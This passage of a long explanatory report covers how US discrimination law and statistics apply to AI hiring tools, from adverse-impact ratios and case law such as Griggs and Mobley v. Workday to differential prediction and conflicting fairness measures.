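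In some cases, analysts compare hires with a wider population. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. An analyst could compare the number of these women with the population of Brooklyn, which they serve, or with that of all New York City, from which the department recruits. Some claims have failed because the claimant chose too broad a population, and no formula can predict which population a court will accept.

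Measured adverse impact depends on which stages of hiring are included, because impact ratios multiply across stages. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.73, below the 0.8 threshold. Someone who examined only the résumé screener or only the interview software would miss this disparity.

A hiring process as a whole can also show less disparity than one of its steps. Suppose a résumé model advances 40% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.70, and interviewers then hire 25% of those men and 35% of those women. Overall, 10% of male applicants and 9.8% of female applicants get jobs. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" approach, agencies look first at the whole process for a job, including every route into it. If they find no adverse impact there, they don't usually examine the individual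 steps. The overall result doesn't help the women whom the model rejected, and the way agencies choose their cases doesn't settle whether the law protects those women.

For AI hiring tools, adverse impact needs to be measured both at each stage and in the final result. A vendor can usually see only the stage its product handles, while the employer can see the final result but may not know which tool caused it. Gerchick and colleagues cite several scholars who warn that auditing a tool in isolation can mislead, because other tools and human decision-makers also evaluate applicants.

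### Pooling jobs and sites

An employer with few applicants for each job may want to add them together. This can create a gap that doesn't exist in any of the jobs. Suppose the call-centre company hires phone agents and technical support staff:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Phone agents | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Technical support | 4 of 20 (20%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
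| Both jobs together | 52 of 100 (52%) | 31 of 100 (31%) |

Women do slightly better than men in each job, but pooling the jobs gives a ratio of 0.60 and a z of about 3.0. Women look worse off in the pooled figures because most of them applied for the job that is harder to get. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Pooling data across sites can also hide a gap in selection rates. If one site selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the combined ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1. An average over a vendor's many clients could hide differences between employers in the same way.

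The Guidelines call for a separate calculation for each job, which avoids the paradox but leaves small samples. A better method is to compare men with women within each job and then combine the differences, as the Mantel–Haenszel test does. But if the company steered women towards technical support, the more crowded job, this method would miss the harm that the steering caused.

### Where the cut-off sits

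Selection rates for a scoring tool depend on the cut-off for passing, and the impact ratio can change greatly with that cut-off. Suppose scores in groups A and B follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. If 84% of group A passes, 69% of group B does, and the ratio is 0.82. If 50% of group A passes, the ratio is 0.62, and if only 16% passes, it is 0.42. The same tool, used on the same applicants, can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule at an employer that rejects few people and fall far short of it at one that rejects most.

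The direction of the gap can also change with the cut-off. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants with a cut-off of 5, white applicants passed more often with a cut-off of 4, and the groups were nearly equal with a cut-off of 3. The estimates are imprecise, so some of this may be noise, but a real reversal is quite possible, because a group whose scores are more spread out can have a larger share of people both at the very top and below a moderate cut-off.

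Many AI hiring tools rank candidates without a fixed pass mark, so the cut-off is wherever the recruiter stops reading. It may be the 50th name for one vacancy and the 200th for another. New York's audits of scoring tools use the median score as the cut-off. This makes the calculation uniform, but the median may be far from the point at which an employer rejects people.

### Very small groups, and combinations of race and sex

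Suppose a company selects about 10% of its applicants, and eight of them are American Indian. Even if the procedure treats them like everyone else, there is a 43% chance that it will select none of them, which would make their impact ratio zero. If it selects two by chance, their rate of 25% becomes the highest, and every group with a rate below 20% then breaches the four-fifths rule.

The agencies limit this problem by expecting yearly calculations only for groups that make up at least about 2% of the local labour force or of the applicants. Employers still have to keep records on smaller groups. The Guidelines also let employers and agencies use figures from a longer period, or from other places that use the procedure in the same way. Combining figures from several places should especially suit AI hiring tools, since one vendor may run the same model for many employers, but the cut-offs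 and the jobs would have to be similar.

Under the Guidelines, employers compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but they don't have to calculate separate rates for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one on a combination of the two, but it can. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and an employer selects 30 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. The selection rates for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants are all 40%. But Black women and white men each have an impact ratio of 0.60.

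New York City requires audits to report results for combinations of race and sex. This improves on the federal approach, but dividing applicants into more and smaller groups also produces more gaps by chance. All these calculations depend on each applicant's race and sex, which employers often do not know.

### How a rule of thumb became "disparate impact"

Researchers in machine learning wanted a measure of discrimination that a computer could calculate, and many of them settled on the four-fifths rule. Watkins and colleagues argue that in doing so they mistook a small part of US discrimination law for the whole. They trace the mistake to a definition from 2015, under which a set of data "has disparate impact" if

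Pr(selected | minority group) ÷ Pr(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8

The formula is similar to the federal four-fifths rule but differs in several ways. The Guidelines describe what enforcement agencies will generally treat as evidence of adverse impact in employment cases, while the formula defines disparate impact for any kind of decision. The Guidelines cover several racial and ethnic groups, while the formula compares only two groups. The formula also divides by the majority group's selection rate, while the Guidelines divide by the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 30% of the majority and 50% of a minority, the formula gives 1.67, which is not disparate impact, but the federal rule gives the majority an impact ratio of 0.60, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The two also treat a ratio of exactly 0.80 differently. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women,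 and men are the majority group, there is disparate impact under the formula but no adverse impact under the four-fifths rule.

According to Watkins and colleagues, a claimant in court must first choose a suitable population and statistical test and show what caused the gap between groups. The employer can then try to justify the practice, they write. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

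The mistake spread through free software for checking models. Watkins and colleagues counted at least 600,000 downloads of such toolkits by early 2022, and most of those they examined suggested a threshold of 0.8. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring-test company pymetrics, called 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another toolkit, Aequitas, applied the threshold to other measures as well, such as the rate of false positives. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold and did not use the term "disparate impact", but one of its users found the 0.8 threshold in a rival toolkit. Some toolkits could also alter the data until the ratio met the threshold, which does not remove the discrimination.

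The critique is right about the formula and the toolkits, but Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the ratio irrelevant to a legal finding. They themselves say that courts only give it less weight, and they chose not to discuss how regulators use it.

The rule has several advantages as a screen. An employer can apply it with four counts and no statistical training. Because it measures the size of a gap, it can flag a large difference among 60 applicants that a significance test would miss. It also does not flag small gaps, which partly answers a complaint by the Office of Legal Counsel that "virtually every employment practice has at least some adverse impact" on some group. It produces a fair number of false alarms, but this is tolerable if a low ratio leads only to a closer look.

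The four-fifths rule may be more useful for AI hiring tools than it was for the paper tests of 1978. A tool that scores 200,000 people will almost always produce statistically significant gaps between groups, so significance no longer separates serious differences from trivial ones. A low ratio is also much less likely to be due to chance when the numbers are that large.

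## What evidence does US discrimination law ask of an employer?

In US law, a finding of adverse impact usually begins the argument about a test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, may then require the employer to prove that the test is related to the job. Judges, Congress and federal agencies have disagreed for more than fifty years about how much proof is enough. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that employers need very little proof.

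### Griggs and Albemarle

The Duke Power Company had kept its Black employees in the lowest-paid department of one of its North Carolina plants. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it added two general aptitude tests to the high-school diploma it already required for the higher-paid departments. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had not studied whether either requirement predicted performance, and employees who had joined those departments before the requirements existed were doing their jobs well.

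In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. An employer that uses such a practice must show that the practice has a "manifest relationship" to the job. Duke Power's belief that its employment tests would improve its workforce did not meet this requirement.

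*Griggs* did not settle what a good study looks like, because Duke Power had none. The Albemarle Paper Company did have one. Four months before its trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the mill and designed a concurrent study of current employees. Managers then ran the study without supervision. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court found four flaws in it:

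- The results were patchy. The company used two supposedly interchangeable forms of one test. In four groups of jobs only one form correlated significantly with performance, and in two groups neither did. Nobody had analysed the jobs, so there was no basis for applying a good result in one group to another.
- Supervisors compared employees in pairs and picked the better worker, without a definition of "better". The Court could not tell what they had been rating.
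- Most of the employees studied were near the top of their lines of promotion, but the company used the tests to fill jobs at the bottom.
- The employees studied were experienced and white, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and not white.

A company validating an AI hiring tool could easily repeat all of these mistakes. The call-centre company would repeat the third if it tuned its score on team leaders and then used the score to hire agents. *Albemarle* also established that, even if a test is job-related, the people suing can still win by showing that another procedure would serve the employer as well with less adverse impact.

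### Every stage counts, and so does human judgment

An employer must justify a selection tool that disproportionately screens out one group, even if the final result is balanced. The Supreme Court ruled this by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had given a written exam to candidates for promotion to supervisor in its welfare department. About 54% of Black candidates passed, against 80% of white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and cited these final figures in its defence. The Court rejected that defence because Title VII protects each person's chance to compete, so the state still had to justify the exam to the Black candidates who failed it.

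Under *Teal*, applicants rejected by a résumé screener can still sue over the screening stage, even if federal agencies take the "bottom line" approach and take no action against the employer.

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended the rule to human judgment. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, had lost four promotions to white candidates chosen by supervisors without formal criteria. The Court held that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims against discretionary decisions like these, because an employer could otherwise escape scrutiny by adding an interview to a test. The American Psychological Association had told the justices that psychologists can validate interviews and ratings too.

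Four justices also wrote that an employer does not always need a formal validation study, even to defend a standardised test. That part of the opinion lacked a majority, but it is the best support in the older cases for a lighter burden of proof.

### Who has to prove what

A year later, in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio*, the Court made these claims harder to win. White workers held most skilled jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, while most cannery workers were not white. The Court said that this imbalance proved little by itself, and that workers had to identify the particular practice that caused it. It also held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, which the workers then had to disprove.

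Congress reversed the second of these rulings in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which still governs such cases. The Office of Legal Counsel describes three steps in a claim that reaches trial. The applicant must first demonstrate that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. Under the Act, to "demonstrate" something means to produce evidence and persuade the court, so the employer loses at the second step if the evidence is evenly balanced.

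An applicant must normally identify a particular practice, but the Act lets them challenge a decision process as a whole if its parts can't be separated for analysis. This may help people rejected by a machine-learned model, because they could challenge the score without showing which of several hundred inputs lowered it.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned an employer that went too far to avoid adverse impact. New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates, 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued.

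The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for those firefighters. An employer may not discard results because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable. The pass rates alone did not give New Haven that basis, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or if it had turned down an equally good alternative. The firm that wrote the exams had interviewed firefighters, ridden along with them and surveyed them about their work. It had also offered to document the exams' validity, but the city had not accepted.

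Validation evidence therefore protects an employer against the legal risks of both keeping a tool and dropping it. Without it, an employer whose tool has a low impact ratio can't tell which risk is greater. Redesigning a tool before using it is safer than cancelling results people have already earned.

### What the Uniform Guidelines demand

Under the Uniform Guidelines, which came out between *Albemarle* and *Teal*, an employer has a duty to validate a procedure only if it has adverse impact. The employer can then either change the procedure to remove the impact or justify the procedure, usually with a validation study. A tool that picks at random and treats every group alike would therefore need no validation.

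An employer may use criterion-related, content or construct evidence, but each has conditions. In a criterion-related study, the correlation with job performance should normally be statistically significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.20 would meet this standard with about 100 agents, but not with the call-centre company's 40.

Content evidence is not acceptable for tests of general traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership, so a maker that claims its puzzle game measures aptitude can't rely on such evidence.

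An employer also needs evidence to support how it uses scores. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants from the top down if ranking has more adverse impact. Pass marks should be reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of proficiency. The employer should also look for alternatives with less adverse impact as part of its study, although under the 1991 Act the applicant must prove that such an alternative exists.

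Most employers that buy an AI hiring tool will want to rely on the vendor's research. The Guidelines allow this on three conditions. The study must clearly show that the tool is valid. Job analyses must show that people in the employer's job and in the job studied do substantially the same main tasks. And the study must have examined whether the tool is fair to each sizeable group in the employer's labour market, if that was technically feasible. The employer must also consider other differences that are likely to affect validity.

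The Guidelines do not accept a vendor's reputation as evidence of validity, and they specifically rule out promotional literature, testimonials, the seller's credentials and figures on how many other employers use the product. If a vendor tells the call-centre company that its score has an average validity of 0.30 across 50 clients, the company needs to know which jobs those clients were filling and how they measured performance. If the vendor withholds these details as trade secrets, the company will have little evidence to show a court.

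### Two exams that courts judged differently

Courts have often used the Guidelines to judge validation studies, though they have not always insisted on every detail. Two cases about written exams for public employees show what can determine whether a court accepts a study.

In *United States v. City of New York* (2009), a federal judge ruled that two entrance exams for city firefighters violated Title VII. The exams' designers set out to measure abstract mental abilities and asked firefighters without expertise in testing to write questions. The city could not show that the questions measured the intended abilities, or that the abilities tested represented what the job requires. It also ranked applicants by small differences in score, and chose pass marks without good evidence that people who scored below them would make worse firefighters.

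*Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016) concerned exams that Boston and other Massachusetts cities used to promote police officers to sergeant. Black and Hispanic officers did worse on them. Most of the other cities made too few promotions to establish adverse impact, and the judges would not let the officers combine the cities' results. Boston had to defend its exam because the adverse impact there was clear.

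Boston relied on content evidence to defend its exam for police sergeants. Job analyses had identified what a sergeant needs to know, and most of the exam asked about that knowledge, such as criminal law and police procedure. Candidates also received credit for education and experience. The exam did not test how well they led people or spoke to them, and Boston's own expert considered it only minimally valid. The trial judge nevertheless accepted it, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one. The officers who sued had proposed broader exams but had not proved that these would have reduced the disparate impact in the years at issue.

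The Boston exam did better partly because knowledge of the law is much closer to a sergeant's daily work than an abstract ability is to a firefighter's. AI tools that infer traits from games or voices are more like the New York exams. *Lopez* also shows that a weak study can still satisfy a court. The outcome can differ under state law. In 2022 a Massachusetts judge, hearing a parallel case against the state agency that designed the exam, found the exam discriminatory.

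Some courts have asked for much more. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), about a running test for transit police in Philadelphia, a federal appeals court held that a pass mark with a disparate impact must reflect the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. The employer eventually met this standard by showing that 70% to 90% of the people who passed the run could meet various physical standards of the job, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed. Few AI hiring tools are likely to show so large a difference between the people they pass and the people they reject.

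### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, told the EEOC that the agency's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The Office argues that if employers must pay for an elaborate study whenever a practice has adverse impact, many will find it cheaper to adjust their hiring by race to avoid that impact. The government would then be pushing employers into discrimination it could not order directly. The Office uses *Ricci* as its main example.

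To avoid this conflict with the Constitution, the Office reads Title VII narrowly, as a way to uncover practices that were probably intended to discriminate. Under this reading, business necessity requires only that a practice be a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, and would impose liability only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". Applicants would also have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap, and that any alternative they propose is equally effective, including in cost.

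The presumption is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power lost that case because it required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests, and the Office's list includes both kinds of requirement. The 1991 Act also places the burden of persuasion on the employer. In the Act, Congress said it meant to codify business necessity as the Court had described it in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*.

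The Office takes much of its softer language from decisions on other statutes, one on housing in 2015 and one on voting rights in 2026. It relies partly on *Wards Cove* for its strict view of alternatives, although the Act ties that concept to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided that case. The constitutional worry is serious, and the Supreme Court has left it open more than once. But the present Court would have to change the statute's meaning considerably to adopt the Office's reading.

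The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the paperwork, counting 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. A report that omits one is incomplete unless the employer can justify the omission. The Office quotes a law professor's view that typical employers find these requirements "incomprehensible", and it cites *Lopez* as an example of the expensive litigation that follows.

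The items the Office quotes are ordinary parts of a research report: how the study measured job performance, the averages and spread of the scores, and any statistical corrections. Readers need to know about the corrections to tell whether a reported validity of 0.37 was originally 0.20. A small employer could well struggle to provide all this, but a vendor selling one tool to thousands of customers could reasonably supply it once, leaving each customer to show that its own job is similar.

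### Older complaints from psychologists

Industrial psychologists had criticised the Guidelines long before the Justice Department did. In *The Uniform Guidelines Are a Detriment to the Field of Personnel Selection* (2011), McDaniel, Kepes and Banks argued that the agencies had kept federal policy tied to the science of the 1970s. In their view, the Guidelines underrate the evidence that validity carries over from one employer to another, and wrongly treat adverse impact as a sign that a test is flawed. The Guidelines also treat the three kinds of validity as separate, which the profession's own standards no longer do.

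These critics and the Justice Department agree that the Guidelines demand too many local studies. Psychologists who favour validity generalization would let an employer rely instead on many earlier studies of the same kind of test, while the Office would presume that a test is job-related without any studies. This difference matters most for new AI hiring tools, because a method nobody used five years ago cannot have a large body of research behind it.

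Civil rights lawyers have defended a stricter test than the Office's. Burrows asks whether a device measures what the job requires, which is a much more demanding standard than whether it might plausibly help.

### What is still in force

The Office's opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. The statute, the Supreme Court's decisions and applicants' right to sue all remain. State discrimination laws also remain, and state attorneys general and civil rights agencies can enforce them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warns employers that rescinding the Guidelines would remove their "validation safe harbor" but not their liability.

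The agencies that wrote the Guidelines are withdrawing them one by one. OPM removed them through an interim final rule that took effect on 31 July 2026, before the 60-day public comment period ended. Federal agencies must still base their selection procedures on sound job analysis. According to HR Daily Advisor, the Labor Department also rescinded its version, which had applied to federal contractors, effective 26 October.

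The EEOC has split its rescission into two rules. One would withdraw the guidance on adverse impact and validation, and the other would end employers' duty to keep records of their validation studies and of how each group fares. The agency listed the first as ready for a final rule, though it had not asked for public comment, and the second as a proposal. Employment lawyers at Seyfarth wrote in *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) that they saw no stated reason for treating the two differently.

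The likely reason is that Congress gave the agency limited power. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that Title VII lets it make binding rules only about procedure, records and reporting. Because the advice on validation was never a binding rule, the agency can withdraw it more easily, and the withdrawal can't change what an employer has to prove in court.

According to Law360, the first rule went to the White House in October, but by early December there was no report that the EEOC had published it. Judges could keep using the Guidelines' principles after a rescission, since many come from professional practice and from *Albemarle*. But they would have less reason to defer to the Guidelines once the agency had rescinded them.

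According to Seyfarth, the EEOC now intends to rely on disparate impact as little as it can. Private lawsuits will therefore probably decide most of what the law requires of AI hiring tools.

### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

The most important of these lawsuits is against Workday, which sells software that employers use to receive and sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he applied for 80 to 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2018 onwards and that its tools discriminated against him. He filed a charge with the EEOC in 2021 and sued in February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

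Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the parties first disputed whether Title VII and similar laws applied to it. Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains. The EEOC, under its previous leadership, supported the suit.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the case to proceed on the theory that it was an agent of the employers. Employers had allegedly handed Workday part of a task they would traditionally do themselves, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet, which applies a rule the employer has chosen. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible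 that no person was involved.

In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a group of applicants aged 40 and over. She found that Workday's use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them could be a single policy affecting them all (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). The legal standard at that stage is low. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes it as the first of two steps, the second being a closer examination after the two sides have exchanged evidence.

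In June 2026, Judge Lin again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had also argued that California's civil rights law did not apply to it, although it is based in California. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of every other state instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

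More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim, and Mobley's side wants to add nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and break up the existing group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined.

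Workday also says that applicants report the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled the features as from 112 that had. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others provided did not include it. If that is right, the applicants suing over age have not yet measured adverse impact by age. These are one side's arguments, and a hearing on them is set for 9 March 2027.

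No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact or are job-related. The age claim has gone furthest, but it may not settle what validation Title VII requires, because under the age discrimination law an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Uniform Guidelines don't cover age, and the Office of Legal Counsel left age claims out of its opinion.

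Employers have always been responsible for the tests they buy, and vendors could leave them to find the evidence of validity. The ruling that a vendor can be an agent already matters because, if the theory survives, a vendor may have to defend its product itself, for every kind of job its customers fill. Workday's argument that each customer configures the software differently may help it defeat a class action, but those differences would also make it harder to defend every use with a single validation study.

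## Can a test that predicts performance still be unfair?

A test can predict job performance well across all applicants and still mislead an employer about one group. Suppose women who score 70 on the call-centre company's test turn out to be better agents than men who score 70. The company will then reject some women in favour of weaker men, even if the test has a high validity coefficient. Psychologists call it differential prediction when the same score predicts different performance for members of different groups.

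### Comparing two lines

The usual way to look for differential prediction is a regression method that Cleary published in 1968. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (2010), write it as an equation that analysts fit to people who have both a score and a performance rating:

performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group) + error

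"Group" is 0 for members of group A and 1 for members of group B. For group A, the b₂ and b₃ terms are therefore zero, which leaves a line with intercept b₀ and slope b₁. For group B, the intercept is b₀ + b₂ and the slope is b₁ + b₃. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, both groups have the same line and there is no differential prediction.

Suppose the company rates performance from 0 to 100 and finds that b₀ is 30, b₁ is 0.40, b₂ is −4 and b₃ is 0. An agent who scored 70 then has a predicted rating of 58 in group A and 54 in group B. If the groups are equally large and have similar scores, a single line that ignores group would predict 56 for both. The test would then over-predict group B's performance, which psychologists treat as a bias in group B's favour.

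The slopes can differ as well. If b₂ is 10 and b₃ is −0.20, group B's line becomes 40 + 0.20 × score. Agents who scored 70 still have predicted ratings of 58 in group A and 54 in group B, but those who scored 30 now have predicted ratings of 42 and 46. The same difference in scores predicts a smaller difference in performance in group B, so a single line for both groups would over-predict the ratings of group B's high scorers and under-predict those of its low scorers.

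To test for such differences, analysts fit the equation with the score alone, then add the group and product terms and check whether the larger equation explains more of the variation in performance. If it does, they drop the product term to see whether the slopes differ between groups, and then the group term to see whether the intercepts differ.

### The usual finding and the challenge to it

Decades of US studies of cognitive tests found that the slope of the line predicting job performance from test scores rarely differed between Black and white workers. Where the intercepts differed, using a single line for both groups usually over-predicted the performance of Black workers. Many psychologists concluded that these tests are not biased against Black applicants, even though the tests screen out a larger share of them than of white applicants.

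Aguinis and colleagues argue that Cleary's method tends to produce this answer whether or not it is true. Most validation studies are too small to detect a difference in slopes; in several reviews, the median sample was about 70 to 110 people. Even a very large study can miss one. An analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery found no difference in slopes between 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers. The critics calculate that it had only a 10% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in its own data, where the validity coefficient was 0.15 for white workers and 0.10 for Black workers.

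They also estimate that using one line for both groups would have wrongly rejected about 250 of those 1,212 Black workers. But in a second sample from the same study, with 6,296 Black workers, they estimate that one line would have wrongly accepted about 1,134. These estimates are fragile, because a change of a few hundredths in the coefficients is enough to switch the error from wrongful rejection to wrongful acceptance.

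The criticism of the intercept finding is stronger. No test is perfectly reliable, and an unusually high or low score is partly luck. Suppose the average score is 60 in group A and 40 in group B, and the test's reliability is 0.80. The best guess at a person's true ability is 80% of their own score plus 20% of their group's average. If two people both score 50, the best guess is 52 for the one in group A and 48 for the one in group B. Even if performance depends on true ability in the same way in both groups, the regression will therefore find that the test over-predicts group B's performance. Aguinis and colleagues calculate that, with a gap of one standard deviation between the groups and 1,500 people, the intercept test would find a difference about 46% of the time, when it should do so only 5% of the time.

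This is a false alarm if taken as evidence about how ability relates to performance. But an employer never sees true ability, and among people who score 50 in this example, those in group B really would perform slightly worse on average.

Berry and Zhao's reply, *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* (2015), avoided the disputed intercept test by calculating over-prediction from meta-analytic averages, corrected for statistical distortions. Cognitive tests still typically over-predicted Black workers' performance, at every level of job complexity and whether or not the slopes differed.

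The evidence on Hispanic applicants is less settled. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (2023), describe a 2020 meta-analysis of 305 samples which found that cognitive tests often under-predict Hispanic workers' performance. A later analysis of 119 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery found over-prediction instead. The dispute is partly about correcting for range restriction, which also divides psychologists over the validity of cognitive tests.

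### When supervisors share the test's bias

Cleary's method treats the measure of performance as correct. If that measure is biased, it can hide bias in the test.

Suppose agents in groups A and B are equally good, but the company's interview software takes 10 points off each group B member's score because of their accent. In group A, real performance is 30 + 0.50 × score. An agent in group B is as good as someone in group A who scored 10 points more, so the line for group B is 35 + 0.50 × score. With an accurate measure of performance, the company would find that group A's line under-predicts group B's performance by 5 points.

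Suppose supervisors dislike the accent too, and rate group B's agents 5 points lower than they deserve. Group B's line becomes 30 + 0.50 × score, the same as group A's, and Cleary's method detects no bias. If supervisors take off 8 points instead, the test appears to favour group B.

Correcting for the unreliability of ratings doesn't help, because supervisors who share a prejudice agree with one another. Meade and Tonidandel (2010) argue that the results of Cleary's method are not enough to conclude that a test is at fault, and the example shows that they are not enough to conclude that it is fair.

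The same doubt applies to the usual finding that tests over-predict Black workers' performance. The large study of the General Aptitude Test Battery relied on supervisors' ratings, and if supervisors underrate Black workers, some of the over-prediction is an error in the ratings. Counting resolved calls would avoid relying on the supervisor's opinion, unless the supervisor also decides who gets the easy calls.

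Machine learning makes a biased criterion more dangerous, because a model trained on biased ratings will learn whatever predicts them. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of managers who rate men lower than women. A model could then learn to use the phrase "my husband" to predict higher ratings, because the speaker is probably a woman. This would raise the model's validity coefficient, since it would predict the biased ratings better.

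### Three kinds of equality that conflict

Even with a perfect measure of performance, people can disagree about what equal treatment means. Take the 200 applicants to the call-centre company again. Of the 100 in group A, 60 would do the job well, and of the 100 in group B, 40 would. The company might want its model to have:

- equal selection rates, so that it advances the same share of each group;
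- equal error rates, so that good workers have the same chance of advancing in both groups, and so do poor ones;
- equal prediction, so that the same share does well in both groups among those who advance, and the same share would have done well among those rejected.

The table shows one model of each kind, with the figure for group A before the figure for group B.

| Model with | Advanced, of 100 | Good workers who advance | Poor workers who advance | Good workers among the advanced | Good workers among the rejected |
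|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 50, 50 | 73%, 85% | 15%, 27% | 88%, 68% | 32%, 12% |
| Equal error rates | 56, 44 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 86%, 73% | 27%, 14% |
| Equal prediction | 60, 20 | 80%, 40% | 30%, 7% | 80%, 80% | 30%, 30% |

A better model could not remove the conflict. Group A has 1.5 good workers for every poor one, while group B has about 0.67. A model that advances 80% of good workers and 20% of poor ones in each group multiplies these ratios by four, so it advances six good workers for every poor one in group A but only about 2.7 in group B. When the error rates are equal, being advanced cannot predict good performance equally well in both groups.

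When two groups have different shares of good workers, equal selection rates conflict with both equal error rates and equal prediction. Selection rates and error rates could both match only if the model advanced good and poor workers at the same rate, which would make it no better than chance. Matching both selection rates and prediction would require the groups to have the same share of good workers. A perfect test would have equal error rates and equal prediction, but it would still advance all 60 good workers from group A and all 40 from group B.

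A test can pass Cleary's check and still seem unfair to the people it rejects. The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, and Cleary's method is closest to equal prediction, but a capable applicant in group B might care more about error rates. In the bottom row of the table, the model predicts equally well for both groups, yet it rejects 60% of the good workers in group B and 20% of those in group A.

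The conflict arises only if the groups really differ in performance. If their ratings differ only because supervisors underrate group B, an accurate measure would show 60 good workers in each group, and one model could satisfy all three standards.

### What a smaller gap costs

One option for employers who want both good predictions and a diverse workforce is to replace cognitive tests with predictors that have smaller group differences, such as biodata and integrity tests.

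Employers can also reduce adverse impact by changing how much each test counts. Pareto-optimisation, which De Corte and colleagues introduced to hiring in 2007, finds the weights that give the highest validity at each level of adverse impact, and the employer then chooses among them. Reweighting helps, but Rottman and colleagues cite research suggesting it helps less than people commonly believe. Some employers also use banding, which treats all scores within a range as equal, though psychologists disagree about it.

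Machine learning lets a developer build the trade-off into training. Rottman and colleagues, who all worked for the interview company HireVue, tried this on recorded interviews from 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organisation. Human raters had made the hiring decisions, and 13,518 of the applicants had since received a performance rating. The model had 16,285 inputs taken from transcripts, mostly whether an applicant had used a particular word. Training minimised a total cost:

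total cost = prediction error + α × (size of the weights) + β × (gaps between groups' average scores)

The α term makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. The β term penalises the model when a group's average score is far from the overall average. With β at zero, the model is trained only to predict the ratings.

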